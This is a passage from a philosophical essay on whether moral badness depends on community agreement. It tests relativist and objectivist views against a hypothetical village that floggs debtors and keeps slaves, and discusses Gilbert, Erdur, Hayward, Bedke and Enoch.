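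This is good evidence that people can misjudge their neighbours' opinions and that correcting the mistake changes what they do. It is a milder case than our village, though, because an average guess of 63% is still a majority. Many of the men knew that most others agreed with them and only underestimated how many. The men's average guess and their actual opinions both meet a simple majority threshold, but only their actual opinions meet a threshold of three quarters. The gap was wider in the later interviews, when men who hadn't seen the results guessed on average that only 44% of their neighbours would agree.

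The result may not extend to every question about women's work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, based on a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women working, but reports markedly different patterns on questions about how their work affects the family. The main experiment also surveyed only men, although the practice restricts women, so even an accurate count of the men's opinions would not show what Saudi society as a whole accepts.

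If beliefs about other people's opinions determined what was bad, someone could make flogging bad in our village by posting a notice of how many villagers actually disapproved of it. Nobody would have changed their mind about flogging, and it would hurt the debtor as much as before. A defender of the actual-agreement account could accept this, since news about what other buyers will pay can change the price of a diamond. But the 620 villagers who already disapproved would be unlikely to say that the notice had made flogging bad. Conditional accounts that require full information avoid the problem, because fully informed villagers would already know what their neighbours thought.

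### Agreeing as a body

In *Modelling collective belief*, Margaret Gilbert (1987) rejects the view that a group believes something when most of its members do. She thinks our ordinary idea of a group's belief is closer to something that the members jointly accept, and the 620 separate opinions lack that joint acceptance.

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) explains that, in the basic case, people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the others, and they all know that everyone has done so. If Bob suggests to Lily that they dance and she says yes, they are jointly committed to dancing together, and normally neither can cancel the commitment alone. People can also jointly commit to believing or valuing something "as a body". They must then speak and act accordingly, at least with one another, whatever they privately think. If someone fails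 to do so, the others have the standing to rebuke them.

Suppose the villagers meet every spring, the magistrate reads out the penalty for unpaid debts, and everyone calls out their assent, including the 620 who privately disapprove. On Gilbert's account, the village would seem to have jointly accepted flogging. If there is no such meeting and people have kept quiet out of fear, they probably haven't expressed readiness for anything, and the village may have no position as a body. Private opinions could be the same in both cases, so a researcher couldn't use an anonymous survey to tell which was true.

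Gilbert says that people who make an agreement gain the right to demand that the others keep it, whatever they have agreed to do. This explains why a villager who called out her assent in spring might owe her neighbours an explanation if she denounced flogging in summer. But Gilbert also says that the nature of the act still matters to what people ought to do all things considered, so the villagers' agreement doesn't show that flogging is all right.

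A debtor who refuses to assent is also a problem, because he isn't a party to the commitment. *Comment on Margaret Gilbert* objects that most people can't choose to leave their families, ethnic groups or states, as an agreement-based view of groups assumes they can. The debtor was born in the village and may have nowhere else to go. If the village's standards apply to him anyway, their authority over him can't come from a commitment he made.

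### Vague boundaries in law and language

Intersubjectivists can reply that a fact may have vague boundaries and still be a fact. Forests exist even though no exact number of trees makes one. If 950 of the 1,000 villagers openly condemned flogging, knew their neighbours did too, and shunned anyone who took part, every measure of agreement would give the same result. Some of Pew's results are almost as clear, at least as a measure of opinion. In Nigeria, 96% of people called homosexuality morally unacceptable, while in Sweden only 1% said this about using contraceptives.

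This reply works in clear cases but creates a problem in the others. If the villagers are evenly split, which is when they most want to know whether flogging is bad for the village, the actual-agreement account may imply that there is no fact about it. Objectivists can also accept that some moral questions have no answer, but they don't have to think that a question lacks one *because* people are divided over it.

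Languages have vague boundaries too. Nobody has decided what share of speakers must use a word before it belongs to English, and dialects blend into one another, but English still has a grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparison between social norms and grammar, since both specify what is acceptable in a group without anyone having designed them. People can also belong to two language communities, because a bilingual speaker can use whichever language her listener understands. The magistrate can't satisfy both of her communities this way, because the village's norm requires her to flog the debtor and the sect's requires her to spare him.

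Law is a closer comparison because, like morality, it tells people what they may do to one another. When two countries' laws conflict, lawyers can often look up rules about which applies, and courts decide the doubtful cases. Morality has no court that everyone recognises, so defenders of the actual-agreement account would need another way to choose between the village and the sect.

The comparison with law does suggest that private opinion is irrelevant. A statute remains the law even if most people secretly dislike it, as long as officials and citizens keep treating it as law. Intersubjectivists could likewise say that a village's moral standards are the ones its people publicly uphold, whatever they think in private. But citizens who dislike a statute can admit that it is the law and still call it bad. If publicly upheld standards settle what is bad, the 620 villagers who think flogging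 is bad are mistaken, even though they are the majority.

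## What each view says when its own standard approves of cruelty

Suppose all 1,000 villagers, including the debtors, openly approve of flogging people who can't pay their debts, and no standard they accept condemns it. They also keep slaves, whom they don't regard as members of the village, and approve of doing so. On the actual-agreement account, neither flogging nor slavery is bad in this village, and many philosophers think this refutes the account. But objectivists face a similar question, since the moral facts they believe in might turn out to permit cruelty.

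### A community that can't be wrong

On the actual-agreement account, the villagers may misapply their own rules, but they can't be wrong to accept their most basic standards. If they come to condemn slavery next year, they won't have corrected an error.

If slavery is bad only because people agree that it is, a lone reformer is mistaken until enough people agree with her, so she can't offer her neighbours evidence that slavery is bad. How she changes their minds also makes no difference. If she bribed the village's storytellers to make slave-owners look ridiculous, and everyone came to condemn slavery as a result, slavery would be just as bad as if she had persuaded people by describing what it does to slaves.

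The actual-agreement account makes moral progress hard to tell from any other change. Suppose one village abolishes slavery and another introduces it. Each acts on the standards it accepts at the time, so on this account neither is ever wrong. We can say that both villages changed, but not that one improved and the other got worse.

### Appealing to deeper standards

Reformers often appeal to something their neighbours already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on the relativist's behalf, that people in the United States argued against slavery before the Civil War, and that progress came when others accepted what their existing values implied. A relativist can say that a society's fundamental standards determine what is bad there, even if people misunderstand those standards. A lone reformer could then be right about slavery even if everyone else in the village disagreed.

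This lets the view count many reformers as right and some changes as progress, because they bring a village's practices into line with its principles. But people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. If the villagers believe that nobody should suffer for bad luck, they could stop flogging debtors who lost a harvest to hail, or they could decide that debtors are an exception. The defender might say that the more basic standard should take priority. But if the more basic standard is the one people hold more firmly, a village more committed to keeping slavery than to fairness ought to give up fairness.

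The reply doesn't help a dissident who rejects the fundamental standards. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether such a person is "necessarily wrong", and on this version of the account she is. If the villagers consistently believe that slaves don't matter, nothing in their code supports her. The encyclopedia also expresses doubt that every apparent case of moral progress was just people working out what they already believed.

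### Letting outsiders use their own standards

A relativist can also change whose standards count. Under *agent relativism*, we judge an act by the standards of the person who did it. Under *appraiser relativism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls more common, we judge it by our own. A visitor who is an appraiser relativist can truthfully say that the villagers' slavery is wrong, and she needn't add that it is all right for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most relativists deny that people need a non-relative standard to judge one society better than another.

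So outsiders can condemn slavery, but the villagers can say just as truthfully that the visitor's people are wrong to let debtors off. The visitor can call the villagers wrong by her own standards, but she can't claim to have noticed something about slavery that they missed.

People who have abolished slavery can call the change progress by their current standards, but so can people who have introduced slavery. A society's present members will tend to think that it has been improving, whatever its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people sometimes come to regard another society's values as better than their own. The change was for the worse by their old standards and for the better by their new ones, and appraiser relativism doesn't explain why it was sensible to change.

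The view that badness depends on agreement helps the reformer inside the village least. She is right by the visitor's standards, but she belongs to the village, whose standards approve of the cruelty. If she may judge by her own standards when nobody else shares them, then one person's attitudes are enough to make something bad, which is subjectivism.

### Fixing the standard by present attitudes

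Another reply addresses the worry that slavery would become acceptable if *we* came to approve of it. Suppose "bad" means "condemned by the standards we accept today". The word "today" fixes the standards, just as "taller than Ben is today" fixes a height that doesn't change when Ben grows. So if everyone approved of slavery a century from now, it would still violate the standards we accept today and would still be bad.

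Dworkin objected that, on a view of this kind, genocide would not have been wicked if human feelings had evolved differently. A defender of the view can reply that, by today's standard, genocide is wicked in that imagined history too. Defenders can apply today's standard in the same way to every past, future or imaginary society, and so give the answer most people want.

But the villagers can do the same with *their* present attitudes. They can truthfully say, in their sense of "bad", that slavery would be fine even if everyone came to condemn it. Neither community is mistaken, because each uses "bad" for a different standard.

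The reply also makes the original objection apply to us instead of the villagers. If today's standards settle what is bad, our basic standards can't be mistaken, and anyone who now rejects them is wrong by definition. Any later change in those standards would take people further from the truth, so moral progress could only mean becoming more like us or applying our standards better.

The reply could give the right answer in every case and still give the wrong reason for it. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Erdur imagines someone who says that slavery is wrong because 2 plus 2 equals 4. Arithmetic couldn't have been different, so we can't describe a situation in which this theory would permit slavery. The theory is still absurd, because arithmetic has nothing to do with what is wrong with slavery. Erdur concludes that when we ask "What if most people approved?", we are asking whether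 people's disapproval is why slavery is wrong. If it isn't, a theory that fixes the standard by today's disapproval still gives the wrong reason.

### Counting only conditional agreement

The villagers' approval might count only if it meets conditions like those that Habermas, Scanlon and Wong propose. If one condition is that slaves have an equal voice, the reformer is right when the villagers and their slaves together would agree with her. A village then makes progress as its standards come closer to the ones people would accept after a better-informed and fairer discussion.

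This reply answers the objection better than the others, but using it means giving up the idea that a community's acceptance is enough to settle what is bad. The defender still has to justify the conditions.

If we repeat the test with full information as the only condition, we can easily imagine slave-owners who know exactly what slavery does to people and would still approve of it. It is much harder to describe a case in which slavery passes if slaves must have an equal voice, because they would have to accept it.

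Cruelty to animals is harder to rule out. Suppose the villagers burn cats for fun, know how much it hurts, and would still approve after a discussion in which every person had an equal voice. An account based only on agreement among persons implies that burning cats isn't bad. Someone could speak for the cats, but the account would have to explain why their pain counts, as with the beaten ox.

### If the objective facts permitted torture

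Objectivists can ask what their view implies if the moral facts are not what they expect. Melis Erdur, Max Hayward and Matthew Bedke argue that this question raises a moral problem for realism.

Erdur starts from the reasons we give for moral judgements. If someone kills an attacker, we may say the killing was permissible because it was self-defence. Someone who says it was permissible because it happened on a Tuesday has made a moral mistake, even though her verdict is right. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant will give different reasons why self-defence matters. If we keep asking why, Erdur thinks, people who base morality on our judgements will eventually say that things are wrong because we judge them to be, while realists will say that an independent reality makes them wrong.

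Erdur thinks both answers are moral mistakes. She argues that genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss it involves, whether or not an independent reality confirms that these are bad. She recommends that we stop giving reasons where our case is strongest. In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she later argued that we should stand firm in our convictions without any general theory of where morality comes from.

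Joshua Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur’s Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that Erdur confuses two kinds of "why". Suppose Newton explains that an object stays at rest because of the law of inertia, and someone asks why that law matters. "Because an independent reality dictates it" adds nothing to the physics, but it answers a philosopher who asks whether the law is real or just a useful invention. In the same way, a realist can say that genocide is wrong because of the suffering, and add that this is true whatever anyone thinks, without offering the addition as a competing reason.

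This seems right, and Erdur comes close to conceding it. She says that someone who only rejected the view that morality rests on our judgements, without adding anything to support the rejection, would be making no mistake. Objectivism doesn't have to add much to that rejection, and Erdur herself seems to believe that genocide is bad whatever anyone's attitudes are.

Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, asks when we would be prepared to change our moral views. Two men may be equally devoted to their partners, but if one would stop caring about his partner because she gained weight, something is already wrong with his devotion. Hayward mainly criticizes the belief in irreducible moral facts that cause nothing. Derek Parfit held that if there were no such facts, nothing would matter. Hayward compares this to a baseball fan seriously believing that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight. Without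 irreducible moral facts, your partner would feel the same pain and you would have made her the same promises. Hayward thinks you would betray her by letting your commitment depend on anything so remote from her.

Bedke presents believers in irreducible moral facts with a dilemma. *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019), a reply to him on a philosophy blog, describes a reliable oracle who reports that most of the things we think bad share an irreducible property, but that one of them lacks it. Suppose the exception is torture for fun. Bedke thinks believers are immoral if they would let the report change their minds about torture, and irrational if they would ignore it, since they claim to be trying to describe just such a property. In a passage the reply quotes, he says this makes moral views "objectionably hostage to a peculiar metaphysical fortune".

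### Enoch's reply

Enoch accepts that if there are no irreducible moral facts, nothing is wrong. But he denies that anyone who believes this must be ready to conclude that torture is all right. Someone who believes that all thinking happens in brains should accept that if he has no brain, he has no thoughts. But if surgeons opened his skull and found it empty, he should give up his theory of thinking, not conclude that he had no thoughts. Philosophers call such an "if" belief *junk knowledge*, because learning that its first half is true would remove our reason to believe the whole. Similarly, if an objectivist who is surer that torture is wrong than of her theory learned that there were no irreducible moral facts, she should give up the theory.

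Enoch also thinks Hayward confuses two meanings of "could". Most people who believe in irreducible moral facts think basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise. Whether a particular flogging was wrong may depend on what the debtor had done, but on this view it couldn't have been all right to torture people for fun, any more than 7 could have been an even number.

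We can still imagine evidence against a necessary truth. We would stop believing Fermat's Last Theorem if every mathematician agreed that its proof was flawed and a computer found a counterexample, but this doesn't mean we now think the theorem is true only by chance. Likewise, an objectivist can admit that she might be wrong about torture without thinking that there is a possible world in which the victims' suffering doesn't matter.

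Hayward anticipates the appeal to necessity. He notes that theists also believe that God exists necessarily if God exists at all, and this doesn't show that there is a God. He adds that Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen deny that moral truths are necessary in the strongest sense, so not every objectivist can make that appeal. He also thinks we can judge people by their attitudes to impossible situations. The time traveller Doctor Who couldn't exist, but it would still be wicked to be willing to torture him. This last point has little force against Enoch, who denies that objectivists need to be willing to torture anyone in any situation.

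In a later paper, *Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm*, Bedke (2022) answers the point about junk knowledge by asking believers in irreducible facts to pick a moral question where they are less sure of their answer than of their theory. On that question they can't simply drop the theory, so their moral view depends on what the facts turn out to be.

That is true, but it may not be objectionable. *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* argues that everyone faces the same problem, using the example of an oracle who throws a hundred-sided die. She uses "F" to mean "bad" if the die lands on 1 to 99, and something else if it lands on 100. She then lists the things that are F.

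To see what we should do, suppose her list matches your beliefs except that it leaves out torture for fun. Say you thought there was one chance in a million that such a list would be correct, and that if "F" means something else, there was one chance in a hundred of getting this list. The probability that "F" means "bad" becomes

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

You should conclude that the oracle almost certainly means something else. But if she had left out breaking promises to the dead, and you had thought a list without it had a 30% chance of being correct, the result would be over 0.999, and you should change your mind. That seems reasonable on a question you were unsure about. Bedke could still object that your doubt about torture has risen from one in a million to about one in a hundred, but that follows from trusting the oracle, and you would have the same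 problem if you didn't believe in irreducible facts.

Hayward's better question for Enoch is why believers thought morality needed irreducible moral facts, if they would keep their moral commitments after learning that there were none. Enoch and Itamar Weinshtock-Saadon address a related puzzle in a talk described on the page for the University of Groningen's *ESPF Colloquium* (2023). Someone who gives up Orthodox Judaism might sensibly regret never having eaten shrimp, but it would be odd for someone who gives up moral realism to regret missing the fun of hurting people's feelings. Enoch and Weinshtock-Saadon agree that realists need to explain this difference. It suggests that we care about other people's feelings directly, not because of a theory about moral facts.

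Hayward's objection applies less clearly to other kinds of objectivism. If badness is harm, as some naturalists think, then an objectivist is right to let her concern for victims depend on whether something harms them. Golub (2021), in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, argues that no version of the moral objection is likely to succeed. He thinks it has no force against minimal realism, the view, similar to Dworkin's, that the claim that torture is objectively wrong is itself part of moral thinking.

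### What our confidence about slavery is evidence for

The actual-agreement account implies that slavery isn't bad for a community that accepts it. Many societies *have* accepted slavery, at least if we count only the people whose opinions those societies counted. So the account's defenders can't use Enoch's reply and say that they would give up the account, and not their opposition to slavery, if they ever found such a community. They must give up the account now or accept what it implies.

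People who think badness depends on agreement can use Blanchard's distinction more successfully by saying that flogging is bad because it hurts, and that the village's standards explain why hurting people counts against an act. This answers the charge that they give the wrong reason, but it doesn't change the verdict on a village whose standards permit flogging. Calling their account a necessary truth doesn't help either, because slavery would then necessarily be acceptable wherever people accepted it. Objectivists who say that torture is necessarily wrong rule out its being acceptable anywhere, but they still have to show that there are objective moral facts.

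Our confidence that slavery is wrong doesn't show that its wrongness is objective, since moral facts could exist without being objective, as Julian thinks they do. To learn anything about what *makes* slavery wrong, we have to ask something else, such as whether it would be wrong in a community that approved of it. Confidence that it would be is evidence against the actual-agreement account. It doesn't favour objectivism over an account that gives slaves an equal voice, because slavery can still be wrong under either view.

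The evidence is also weaker than it feels, because when we imagine a society that approves of slavery, we judge it with the attitudes we already have. A villager who approved of flogging might be just as sure that it would be right even if everyone turned against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that relativists have a point when they say that calling the Holocaust objectively wrong begs the question against them, but adds that we may still have more reason to trust that conviction than to trust any argument for relativism. Whether we do depends on how good the arguments are. Harman's argument rests on a controversial link between moral demands and what a person could be moved to do, and most people will find that link less certain than the claim that slavery was wrong in societies that approved of it.

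Conditional accounts do better because no slave society has met their conditions. Slave-owners didn't give slaves an equal voice, so their approval shows little about what everyone would have accepted in a fair discussion. To show that such an account permits slavery, a critic has to imagine a fair discussion in which slaves accept it, and we are much less sure what people would say there than what real societies approved of. Critics have a stronger case when the victims are animals. Crowds used to watch dogs attack a chained bear, knowing that the bear was in pain, and a discussion that gave every person an equal voice would still have excluded the bear.
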